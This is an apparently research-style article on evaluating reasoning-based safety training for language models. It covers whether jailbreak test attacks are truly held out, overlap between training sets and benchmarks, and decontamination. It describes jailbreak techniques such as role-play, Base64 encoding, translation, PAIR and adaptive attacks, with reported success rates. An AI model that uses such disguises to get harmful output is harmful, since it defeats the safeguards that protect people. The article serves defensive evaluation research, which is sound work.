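# What counts as a held-out attack in evaluations of reasoning-based safety training

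## How reasoning-based safety training is done and tested

Reasoning-based safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. A developer fine-tunes the model (continues its training) on a small set of chosen examples, each with written reasoning about safety before the answer. The model then produces similar reasoning for new prompts. The method developed alongside reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Reasoning alone did not make these models safe. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve reasoning models in *SafeChain* and found that none did well on both safety benchmarks they used.

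Papers on the method often report that the trained model also resists jailbreak attacks that were not in its training data. Researchers call such attacks unseen, held-out or out-of-distribution. How much those terms mean depends on how the researchers built the training set and the test.

### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and refusals

A harmful request is a plain statement of what an attacker wants. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a mild example that asks for the business model of a fake charity whose owner keeps the donations. A refusal is a response in which the model declines the request. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the same plan by disguising the request, for example by placing it inside a role-play. The disguise can often be reused with other requests, and a reusable disguise is called a jailbreak template. An attack family is a group of attacks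 that work on the same principle, such as persuasion, encoding or slow escalation over several turns. An attack generator is a program or second language model that produces disguised prompts in bulk.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, write a jailbreak as a transformation $T$ of the harmful request, to which the model $M$ gives a response $R$:

$$P_{\text{jailbreak}} = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_{\text{jailbreak}})$$

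The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the response $R$ fulfils the intent of the original request $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge compares $R$ with the original request rather than the disguised prompt because the disguise may make the intent unrecognisable. A test prompt can be new in either its request or its disguise.

A model can also refuse too much. To test for this, Chao and colleagues pair the fake charity request with a harmless question about businesses that misused charitable donations. A well-trained model should answer the harmless question.

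### The training pipeline

In most versions of the training, researchers collect harmful requests, have a teacher model write reasoning and an answer for each, filter the results with a judge model, and fine-tune on what is left. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) documents each step in enough detail to serve as the standard case.

They began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing sources and kept 40,961 after removing near-duplicates. They used three measures of similarity: shared word sequences, weighted word counts and sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). This deduplication compares training prompts only with one another, so it does not check whether they are too similar to test prompts. Removing training prompts for that reason is a separate step called decontamination.

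GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then sorted the requests into eight harm categories. For each category, the researchers had written a policy with an objective and rules for responding. The teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, received each request with the matching policy and wrote out its reasoning and a final answer. The stored example contains the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy as a separate input, so the student model learns to recall the relevant rules without being given them. This idea comes from deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its o-series models.

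GPT-4o then scored every example on three points: whether it was safe, whether it applied the right rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. The researchers kept only the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three. To keep the set varied while cutting it to 1,000, they repeatedly removed examples from over-represented sources and categories. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the result took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

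Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, put this kind of training into a single expression, which the fine-tuning tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\varphi(x,y)=1\}\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from the collection $\mu$, $y$ is the teacher $p_T$'s response to it, and $p_\theta$ is the student. The term $\varphi(x,y)$ is 1 when the judge accepts the response and 0 when the judge rejects it, so rejected responses drop out of the sum. Reducing the expression makes the student more likely to generate the accepted responses. The student's behaviour therefore comes from the prompts, the teacher, the judge, and the student's initial weights.

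Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, a large public collection of direct and disguised prompts, and had a teacher model, a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, answer each one five times. They kept an instruction only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, passed all five answers. Lee and colleagues point out that such a rule keeps a prompt with probability $\alpha^5$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that a single answer passes. The filter therefore favours prompts that were easy for the teacher to answer safely. It keeps a prompt 59% of the time if each answer has a 90% chance of passing, but only 3% of the time if that chance is 50%.

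Some methods train a model on its own outputs instead of an outside teacher's. Lee and colleagues add an instruction that labels the prompt as harmful, then have a frozen copy of the model being trained write the training answers. In *STAR-S* (2026), the model writes its own reasoning over a set of safety rules, and a moderation model filters the output.

### Answer-only training and reinforcement learning

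Answer-only safety training uses the same kind of requests as reasoning-based training, but its examples go straight to the refusal or safe answer. It is the natural control for claims about reasoning, though researchers build it in different ways. Wang and colleagues deleted the reasoning from their 1,000 examples and changed nothing else, so a gap between the two trained models comes from the reasoning text. Lee and colleagues cut the reasoning from refusals but kept it for harmless prompts. Jiang and colleagues paired their own prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. This changes the model that wrote the answers as well as removing the reasoning, so either change could cause a difference in scores.

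Developers who use reinforcement learning usually apply it after fine-tuning. The student writes its own responses, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes this sequence, with a stronger model as the teacher during fine-tuning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate reward in *SAVeR²*. They first fine-tune the model on structured safety reasoning, then score its responses with a weighted sum of four parts, which reward an explicit safety assessment in the reasoning, the absence of harmful content anywhere in the response, agreement between reasoning and answer, and useful advice alongside a refusal.

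Reinforcement learning affects held-out testing in two ways. Fine-tuning uses the judge only to select examples, but reinforcement learning trains the student to raise the judge's score, so the student can learn the judge's quirks along with its standards. Sun and colleagues also draw on a pool of both general and adversarial harmful prompts for reinforcement learning, so an account of what the model was trained on has to include them.

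### The test pipeline

The test starts from a benchmark, a fixed list of harmful requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Researchers may first use a jailbreak method to disguise the requests. They then collect the model's responses and score how harmful they are. Without a jailbreak, the test measures only whether the model refuses direct requests.

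Results come in one of two forms. For a harmful request $y$ and $N$ test prompts $x_i$ meant to elicit it, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's response and the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the response carries out the request and 0 if not. Wang and colleagues report the safe rate instead:

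$$\text{Safe rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

with $s_i$ equal to 1 if the judge marks response $i$ as safe. On their four benchmarks, 1,033 prompts in all, the average safe rate of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 55.7% to 94.6% after training.

The attack success rate equals 100% minus the safety rate only if the same judge applies the same criterion to the same responses. A response can contain harmful material unrelated to the request. A judge of general safety would mark that response unsafe, but Mazeika and colleagues' classifier should not count it as a successful attack. Some judges also give partial scores. Souly and colleagues give a refusal zero and score any other response by averaging how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a vague answer scores lower than a usable one.

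Other evaluation choices also affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the response alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods. The number of responses sampled per request matters too. Jiang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter R1 model responded safely to StrongREJECT requests 35.3% of the time, but only 15.0% of the requests received five safe responses out of five. For reasoning models, results can also depend on whether the judge sees the reasoning or only the final answer. In 22.4% of the R1 family's responses on the same benchmark, Llama Guard marked the final answer safe but the reasoning before it unsafe.

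Five benchmarks come up again and again:

- **AdvBench**, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has about 500 harmful instructions (later papers count 520) and a separate set of 500 harmful text strings.
- **HarmBench** has 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image.
- **JailbreakBench** has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, with a harmless counterpart to each.
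- **StrongREJECT** has 313 harmful requests in six categories, chosen so that a reader can check the answers.
- **WildJailbreak**, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has 262,000 training prompts with responses, both direct and disguised, harmful and harmless, plus a smaller evaluation set.

The makers of these collections took some of their prompts from one another. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives.

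### Where training and test can meet

Papers on reasoning-based safety training rely heavily on transfer to unseen attacks as evidence. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reports strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, and *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that ordinary refusal training fails on out-of-distribution attacks while training on safety reasoning does better. A model that had only learned which prompts to refuse should fail when a harmful request is disguised in a new way. If a model trained to reason still refuses, reasoning has presumably let it apply its judgment about harm to the new case. This inference holds only if the new case differs from the training prompts in the respect that matters. If training and test share material, a model might refuse because the prompt resembles one from training, and the score would look the same.

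The two pipelines can share material at five points:

| Shared material | Place in training | Place in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Prompts in the training set | Requests in the benchmark |
| Jailbreak templates and attack generators | Disguised training prompts | Disguises put around the requests |
| Harm categories and policy texts | Sorting of prompts; rules given to the teacher | Categories that the benchmark covers |
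| Teacher and base models | Author of the training answers; starting weights | Benchmark prompts that these models may already have met |
| Judge models | Filter or reward | Scorer |

Mazeika and colleagues forbid developers to tune a defence on HarmBench's test requests or on requests with the same meaning, and they recommend scoring with a classifier that was not used in development. These precautions cover requests and judges, but whoever runs the test still decides how to handle templates, categories and teacher models.

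For the SafeChain experiment, Jiang and colleagues took both their training prompts and 250 jailbreak test prompts from WildJailbreak, and they used Llama Guard both to filter the training answers and to score the test. On these test prompts, the safe rate of their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 49.6% to 61.2%. The model gained more on StrongREJECT, a separate collection, where its safe rate rose from 36.4% to 53.4% under the same judge. Overlap in the source of prompts is therefore a reason to check a result, but it does not by itself show that the result is inflated.

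## What it can mean for an attack to be held out

Xu and colleagues write a jailbreak prompt as $T(P_{\text{harm}})$, where $P_{\text{harm}}$ is a harmful request and $T$ is the disguise applied to it. Either part may have appeared in the model's training, so a test attack can have a new request, a new disguise, both or neither.

The notation works only if the disguise leaves the intent intact. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, make this an explicit assumption. They separate the meaning of a prompt, $z$, from surface features such as wording and framing, and assume that a disguise changes only the surface:

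$$z\big(T(P_{\text{harm}})\big) = z(P_{\text{harm}})$$

A model that responded only to meaning would treat a disguised prompt exactly as it treats the plain one, provided the disguise left the meaning unchanged. Some disguises change the meaning, however. For example, one known attack rewrites the request in the past tense, which turns some requests into reasonable questions about history, and it is then no longer clear that the model should refuse.

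### Four combinations of request and disguise

Suppose a model's safety training included the fake-charity request from JailbreakBench, disguised as a role-play. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, use a similarly mild request, which asks for the tools to cut down a stop sign. With translation into another language as a second disguise, a tester can build four prompts:

| | Role-play (in training) | Translation (new) |
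|---|---|---|
| **Fake charity (in training)** | The model has met both parts, so a refusal may be recall. | The model has to recognise a known request in a new disguise. |
| **Stop sign (new)** | The model has to judge a new request in a known disguise. | The model has met neither part. |

A model that refuses the stop-sign request in a role-play may have judged the request, or it may have learned to refuse role-plays. A harmless request in the same role-play would distinguish the two. Similarly, a model that refuses the translated charity request may simply refuse anything about fake charities. A harmless question about charity fraud, translated the same way, would test for that.

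Published tests differ in whether the requests or the disguises are new. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained on 100 HarmBench requests paired with disguised versions from PAIR, an attack generator in which one language model writes and refines prompts against another. It tested on 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format, so the requests were new but the type of disguise was not. Wei and colleagues tested nearly the reverse, applying newly designed disguises to 32 requests taken or adapted from the attack testing that OpenAI and Anthropic had done on their own models. That testing had informed the models' safety training, but the new disguises succeeded on all 32 requests.

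### Levels of strictness

Requests and disguises can also be new to different degrees. A paraphrase of a training prompt is new in a weaker sense than a request about a kind of harm that the training never covered. The following levels run roughly from the least strict to the most strict:

| What is new | Example | A good result would show | It would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A paraphrase of a training prompt | The model does not depend on exact phrases | Whether it has learned more than a list of requests |
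| Request | A different aim within a familiar kind of harm | Refusal extends across that kind of harm | Whether it extends to other kinds |
| Harm category | Fraud, when training covered only violence | The model applies a broader idea of harm | Whether a disguise can hide the harm |
| Template | Another role-play | The model does not depend on one script | Whether it copes with other kinds of disguise |
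| Attack family | Encoding, when training covered only role-play | The model can find a request under an unfamiliar kind of disguise | Whether the result depends on one source of prompts |
| Attack generator | Prompts from a program that supplied no training data | The result does not depend on one program's habits | Whether an attacker who studies the defence gets through |
| Adaptive attacker | Attacks tuned against this defence | The defence withstood that attacker with that budget | Whether a better or more patient attacker would succeed |

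These levels form two separate scales. Wording, request and category describe what the attacker wants, while template, family and generator describe how the attacker asks for it. Persuasion attacks built on requests from the training set would rank high on the second scale but at the bottom of the first, so a complete claim that an attack is held out needs to give a level on both.

The order of family and generator is also not strict, because a generator can be new to the model and still produce role-play, one of the oldest families. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, tested its models on PAIR. When the researchers read the successful attacks, they found that most built a virtual role or scenario.

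Whether an attack belongs to a new family depends on how attacks are classified. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by their main mechanism, and they place both persuasion attacks and the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which ask the model to play an unrestricted character, under human-designed strategies. If a model is trained on those prompts and tested on persuasion attacks, the test uses a new family if the tester separates role-play from persuasion, but only a new template under the seven types. A claim that a family is new should therefore name the taxonomy it uses.

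An attacker who searches for a way past a particular defence may end up using a familiar template, so an adaptive attack need not look new. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), fixed templates succeeded 30% of the time against the undefended Phi-4-reasoning model, and an attacker trained against that model succeeded 97% of the time.

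An attack can also be absent from the training data but familiar to the people who build the defence. After reading the successful PAIR prompts, Wang, Qin and colleagues placed an extra guideline about roles before each query. PAIR's success rate against their 8-billion-parameter model then fell from 68% to 14%. The training set contained no PAIR prompts, but PAIR had influenced the defence, so only the 68% is a held-out result. Wei and colleagues guarded against the same problem from the attacker's side. They call a set of 317 requests held-out because they did not look at it until they had collected their data, so the requests had no influence on the design of the attacks.

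### Independence of the teacher and the judge

Two further conditions concern the models around the experiment, and each can fail even when the attack is entirely new.

A teacher model is independent of the test if it had not learned to handle the test's requests or disguises before it wrote the training answers. If the teacher is independent, a student that does well on the test did not inherit prepared responses from the teacher. The student's own starting weights may still have contained such responses.

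A judge model is independent if it took no part in filtering or rewarding the training answers. A good score from such a judge means the student did not merely learn what one judge accepts. The score can still be wrong, since two judges that were trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Wang, Qin and colleagues trained only on plain harmful requests, so the disguises in their tests were new. But the judge was not held out, because they used Llama Guard 3 both to check the training answers for refusals and to measure the attack success rate.

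### Mismatched generalization

The idea that jailbreaks succeed because they differ from the safety data goes back to Wei and colleagues, who called it mismatched generalization. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that it never practises using safely. Their other explanation for jailbreaks was competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

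Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. Large models learn to read it during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably contains few harmful requests in that form, so the model understands the request but does not refuse it. Wei and colleagues extend this explanation to ciphers, translation and unusual output formats. Researchers still use the explanation, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by the same two explanations.

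The explanation is a reason to test on held-out attacks, because it predicts that safety training will fail on inputs unlike its examples. But Wei and colleagues inferred the gap from how the models behaved and from what safety data are likely to contain. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) call this an assumed shift, meaning that researchers assume a difference between training and test data without checking it. Sometimes they cannot check, because the training data are closed. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on language processing and found that the share of assumed shifts had grown in preceding years. They suspect that the main cause is the use of large, closed training datasets.

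A jailbreak that exploits mismatched generalization is out-of-distribution only relative to the safety data. The model has to understand the disguised request for the attack to work, so the disguise must rely on things the model learned in pretraining.

Even that comparison is incomplete when the model has already had safety training on unpublished data. Wang, Qin and colleagues label a cipher attack out-of-distribution. It succeeded 58% of the time against a raw Llama 3.1 model that they had trained to refuse, but never against the instruction-following version of Llama 3 before they trained it. The label describes their own training set correctly in both cases, but no one could have predicted from it how either model would behave. To credit new training with resistance to an attack, researchers need the same model's score from before that training.

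### The dispute over "out-of-distribution"

Outside safety research, the term already had more than one meaning. Hupkes and colleagues describe a covariate shift as a change in the inputs $x$ that leaves the right output $y$ for each input unchanged:

$$p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

A disguised request fits this description. The prompt looks different, and refusal is still the right response.

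According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs use "out-of-distribution" only for a change in meaning, where the test inputs belong to classes that the training data did not contain. By that standard, a familiar request in a new disguise is not out-of-distribution, though a new harm category would come closer. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the term's ambiguity can make progress in limited cases look like general progress. They distinguish four kinds of out-of-distribution data and offer a template for stating which kind a study covers. For text, researchers have no agreed mathematical description of what lies outside a distribution, as *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) acknowledges.

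Papers on jailbreak defences use "held out" for several different tests. Some apply it to any attack from a dataset that wasn't used in training. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains a harmful-prompt detector on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tests it on another, WildJailbreak, and for that reason calls the test "an out-of-domain evaluation". *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares judge models, calls its test data out-of-distribution because "No examples from these benchmarks are included in the training pool". But benchmark makers borrow prompts from one another, so the same request can still enter the training pool through another dataset.

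Other researchers treat an attack as held out if its disguise did not appear in the safety training data. Wang, Xu and colleagues put no jailbreaks in their safety data, "keeping attack-wrapped evaluation out of distribution for this stage". The words "for this stage" are important because their model had already trained on 72,000 trick questions with hidden traps in the wording. They report that 681 of these touched on safety and that they did not test the effect of removing them. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, likewise describe the attacks they test as out-of-distribution because their safety training used only plain harmful requests.

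*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims better resistance to out-of-distribution jailbreaks after training on direct prompts alone. Some of those prompts come from WildJailbreak, and one of the tests uses disguised prompts from the same dataset. The disguises in that test are new, but the requests behind them may not be. Comparing the training and test prompts would show whether they overlap.

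"Unseen" is no more precise than "held out". *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports "strong generalization to unseen jailbreak attacks" for a detector that did not use attack-specific labels. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, "unseen" refers to 85 requests that the attacking model had not trained on. A good defence score on those requests gives some evidence of how far the attacker's skill carries over to new requests, but what the defended model saw in training is a separate question.

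Tests labelled "in-distribution" can also contain new requests. Wang, Qin and colleagues sorted their tests by disguise alone, so they gave that label to plain requests from HarmBench and another benchmark, although their training requests came from a third collection. By the levels above, those tests use new requests unless the collections overlap.

### Whether any attack is fully new

One could object that these distinctions between seen and unseen attacks are arbitrary because no attack is fully new. Xu and colleagues note that human-designed attacks tend to recycle fixed patterns. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators labelled the techniques in a collection of jailbreak conversations and gave most conversations more than one label. Role-play appeared 331 times in combination with other techniques. If new attacks are mostly recombinations, every test attack shares something with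 an earlier one.

Image recognition has the same problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares it to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap, and replaces the single dividing line with degrees. The researchers generated 64 sets of 5,000 images and arranged them by how far they depart from the original data in meaning and in appearance. A similar scale for jailbreaks would grade the request and the disguise separately.

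Wang, Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical version for disguises. Let $\delta_T$ be the change in surface features that a disguise $T$ produces. Let $\Pi$ be a projection that keeps only the part of the change lying in directions that the training data covered. The overlap between the disguise and the training is then

$$\cos \alpha_T = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Pi\,\delta_T \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta_T \rVert^2}}$$

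At an angle of zero, the disguise changes the prompt only in ways that the training covered, and at 90 degrees only in ways that it missed. In the paper's simplified model, low training error limits how much the covered part of the disguise can disturb the trained model's internal representation of the request, but guarantees nothing about the rest. The paper did not measure the angle in its experiments and treats the result as a qualitative explanation. The idea that attacks can be new by degree is therefore coherent, but the formula can't yet be used to sort actual attacks.

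The better reply to the objection is that a claim does not need full newness. It needs only to name the respect in which the test is new. Hupkes and colleagues provide a way to write this down. Choose a property $\tau$ of the data, such as the attack family, and let one rule decide which values of $\tau$ may appear in training and another decide which may appear in the test:

$$p_{\text{train}} = p\big(x, y \mid f_{\text{train}}(\tau) = \text{true}\big), \qquad p_{\text{test}} = p\big(x, y \mid f_{\text{test}}(\tau) = \text{true}\big)$$

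An attack is held out with respect to $\tau$ if no value of $\tau$ satisfies both the training rule and the test rule. Training and test may share everything else. For example, a test of new requests is no weaker for using a role-play that borrows from many earlier ones, as long as the request in it is new.

The reply has limits. Deciding whether two requests count as the same requires a measure of similarity and a threshold. Categories and families need a published list, or a tester can make an attack count as new by redrawing the boundaries. The reply also doesn't help a paper that claims resistance to "unseen attacks" in general, because a test at one level is weak evidence about stricter ones. A claim that a model refuses new HarmBench requests in PAIR disguises is narrower, but another researcher can check that the requests are new by comparing the training and test lists.

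## Harmful requests shared by training sets and benchmarks

A benchmark can repeat requests from a training set even when the two have different names, because the people who build training sets and benchmarks copy from the same few collections. Shared requests can raise the safe rate because the model may repeat a refusal it learned for the exact prompt or a close paraphrase. The model may also have learned to refuse any request with phrasing common in one collection, such as the opening "Write a tutorial on how to". Comparing the two lists of prompts will find exact copies easily and paraphrases with some effort, but not these shared patterns of phrasing.

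### Where benchmark requests come from

Many benchmark requests go back to two collections from 2023. One is AdvBench, whose 520 requests a language model generated. The other belongs to the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition whose requests later became part of HarmBench. Chao and colleagues took 45 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests from these two collections. Souly and colleagues produced a larger share of StrongREJECT themselves and drew the rest from a wider range of sources:

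| Source of the requests | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| New for the benchmark | 55 | 221 |
| AdvBench | 18 | 25 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, later HarmBench | 27 | 0 |
| "Do Anything Now" collection | 0 | 35 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0 | 12 |
| HarmfulQ | 0 | 11 |
| Three smaller sources | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | **100** | **313** |

Accounts of StrongREJECT's sources disagree, partly because the paper gives two sets of figures. Its main text rounds the AdvBench and "Do Anything Now" shares to 10% each, but its detailed breakdown lists 25 requests (8%) from AdvBench and 35 (11%) from "Do Anything Now".

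The table shows which pairings of training set and benchmark risk testing a model on requests it was trained on. For a model fine-tuned on all of HarmBench, JailbreakBench can repeat up to 27 training requests. StrongREJECT should repeat few or none, because it took nothing from HarmBench. For a model fine-tuned on AdvBench, both benchmarks can repeat training requests.

New requests are not always independent of old ones. Chao and colleagues took some of their topics from an earlier jailbreak paper. Souly and colleagues generated some of their requests with GPT-4 and a second language model, following the method behind the "Do Anything Now" collection. Other researchers who ask similar models for harmful requests may get similar lists.

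Souly and colleagues also filtered the prompts they borrowed. They removed near-duplicates, tested the rest on nine well-known models, and dropped those the models readily answered. They then discarded vague or unanswerable prompts by hand. Only 25 of AdvBench's 520 requests remained. The filter favours requests that safety-trained models already refuse, so StrongREJECT leaves such models little room to improve. Wang and colleagues measured a safe rate of 99.0% on StrongREJECT for the standard instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B before any further training.

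If models had learned particular AdvBench requests, attacks should succeed less often on those requests than on new ones. Chao and colleagues compared attack success by source for three attacks and found it fairly consistent. Where the sources differed, the attacks often did worse on the new requests, the opposite of what memorising would produce. They attribute this to the mix of harm categories in each group. The comparison includes only 18 AdvBench requests, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also covers models from 2023 and early 2024, and the published lists have had more time to enter the training data of later models.

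### Repetition inside a benchmark

AdvBench also contains repeated requests. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520, nearly 5% of the set, so a model that learns to refuse that one request gains almost five percentage points on the benchmark.

Golchin and Wetter measured the repetition by comparing every request with every other in the same dataset. They called a request unique if its similarity to every other request fell below a chosen threshold. For comparison, they used samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reasoning that safety prompts should vary at least as much as mathematics problems.

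At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench requests were near-identical to another AdvBench request, and at 0.99 more than 11% were. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics sample. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its requests having a near-duplicate at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the matching mathematics sample.

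Some of this gap probably comes from format. AdvBench requests are single sentences with stock openings, and short sentences that open the same way tend to score as similar even when their aims differ. Mathematics problems usually run to several sentences with their own names and numbers. But format cannot explain the 24 bomb requests or the near-exact copies that score 0.99.

Near-copies within a benchmark matter most when researchers split it into a training part and a test part. If they put a random 80% of the items into training, and a test item has one near-copy, that copy has an 80% chance of being in the training part. With two near-copies, the chance that at least one is there is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%. The model has therefore trained on close versions of many test requests, even though the two parts share no items.

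### The sources and results of STAR-1

STAR-1's 18 sources cover most of these lines of descent. Wang and colleagues collected 529,816 prompts, 84% of which came from WildJailbreak (261,000) and BeaverTails, another public safety dataset (185,100). They call all the prompts harmful instructions, but WildJailbreak also contains harmless ones. They later set aside prompts that fitted no harm category, partly to remove harmless ones.

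The small sources matter more for overlap with the tests. They include 300 requests from HarmBench, 100 from the Trojan Detection Challenge, 100 from MaliciousInstruct and 200 from HarmfulQ. AdvBench is not on the list, but two of the listed collections, HEx-PHI and UltraSafety, took requests from it. Through shared sources alone, the pool could have contained up to 45 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests and 48 of StrongREJECT's 313. These are upper limits because only part of each collection was reused in later ones.

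A final balancing step cut the 2,368 examples that had passed the earlier filters to 1,000, by repeatedly removing the example $x$ with the highest value of

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = p_s(x)\, p_c(x)$$

where $p_s(x)$ is the share of the current set that comes from the same source as $x$, and $p_c(x)$ is the share in the same harm category. The value is zero unless both shares are at least average. A small source such as HarmBench therefore loses nothing at this stage, while large sources shrink around it. Balancing makes the training set more varied, but it also raises the proportion of requests from the collections most closely related to the benchmarks. The published chart of sources groups HarmBench with nine other small collections, so it does not reveal how many HarmBench requests are in the final 1,000.

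Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on four benchmarks. The fourth column of the table below covers 370 toxic prompts they selected from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. Each cell gives the safe rate in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Model size | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | WildChat | WildJailbreak |
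|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.2 → 93.3 | 19.0 → 96.0 | 52.7 → 87.0 | 53.2 → 84.8 |
| 7 billion | 36.1 → 99.0 | 37.0 → 98.0 | 58.4 → 88.4 | 50.0 → 87.6 |
| 8 billion | 59.1 → 100.0 | 42.0 → 99.0 | 68.4 → 86.8 | 53.2 → 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 68.4 → 100.0 | 52.0 → 99.0 | 77.6 → 90.5 | 60.0 → 92.8 |
| 32 billion | 74.1 → 100.0 | 61.0 → 99.0 | 80.0 → 91.6 | 58.4 → 93.6 |
| **Average gain (points)** | **47.3** | **56.0** | **21.4** | **35.4** |

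The largest gain came on JailbreakBench, where overlap by descent is also greatest, but differences in difficulty explain the order of the gains at least as well as overlap does. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT consist of plain requests, which are easier to recognise as harmful. Without STAR-1 training, the ordinary instruction-following versions of these models were safe on 95% to 97% of JailbreakBench but on no more than 86% of the WildChat prompts.

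A second comparison counts against overlap as the main cause. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on another 1,000 of the 40,961 examples left after deduplication, this time choosing ones with middling quality scores. It averaged 83.9%, compared with 93.3% after training on the top-scoring examples. Both sets had been through the same check against the test prompts, so the quality of the reasoning and answers probably explains much of the difference, although the two sets contained different requests.

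WildJailbreak needs more careful interpretation than the other tests because it was also the largest single source of the training pool. Wang and colleagues chose 250 of its jailbreak prompts at random for the test but do not state whether these came from its training part or its evaluation part. WildChat also overlaps with the training pool's sources, since it was one of the chat collections used to build WildJailbreak. Wang and colleagues describe both tests as "harder OOD scenarios", meaning out-of-distribution. The claim that these tests were new depends on how well the check of the training data against the test prompts worked.

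### What decontamination catches and misses

Wang and colleagues used their three measures of similarity twice, once to compare training prompts with each other and once to compare them with the test prompts. In the second comparison they removed a training prompt if it

- shared a run of eight consecutive words with a test prompt,
- had a weighted word-count similarity above 0.6, or
- had a sentence-embedding similarity above 0.7.

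To show how the word-based filters behave, the table compares three possible training prompts with a harmless test prompt: "Write a short letter asking my landlord to repair the broken kitchen window." The similarity measure counts every word equally, which is a simplification.

| Training prompt | Longest shared run | Word similarity | Same aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a short letter asking our landlord to fix the broken kitchen window." | 5 words | 0.85 | Yes |
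| "Draft a note to the owner of my flat about mending cracked glass." | 1 word | 0.31 | Nearly |
| "Write a short letter asking my landlord to return my deposit." | 8 words | 0.69 | No |

The eight-word filter misses the first paraphrase because changing "my" to "our" and "repair" to "fix" breaks up the shared text. It removes the deposit letter, which has a different aim, because the opening is the same. In a collection as formulaic as AdvBench, this filter would discard many requests that are new in substance and keep lightly edited copies.

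The word-count filter ignores order. It gives each word $t$ in a prompt a weight

$$w_t = \text{tf}_t \cdot \log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $\text{tf}_t$ is how often the word occurs in the prompt, $N$ is the number of prompts in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. Common words such as "the" get low weights and rare words high ones. The filter then takes the cosine between the two lists of weights, $a$ and $b$:

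$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

With equal weights, the first paraphrase shares 11 of 13 words with the test prompt and scores 0.85, well above 0.6, so the filter catches it even though the eight-word rule missed it. The letter about cracked glass shares only "a", "to", "the" and "my", so it scores 0.31 and passes. Its score would be even lower in practice, because those words would get very low weights.

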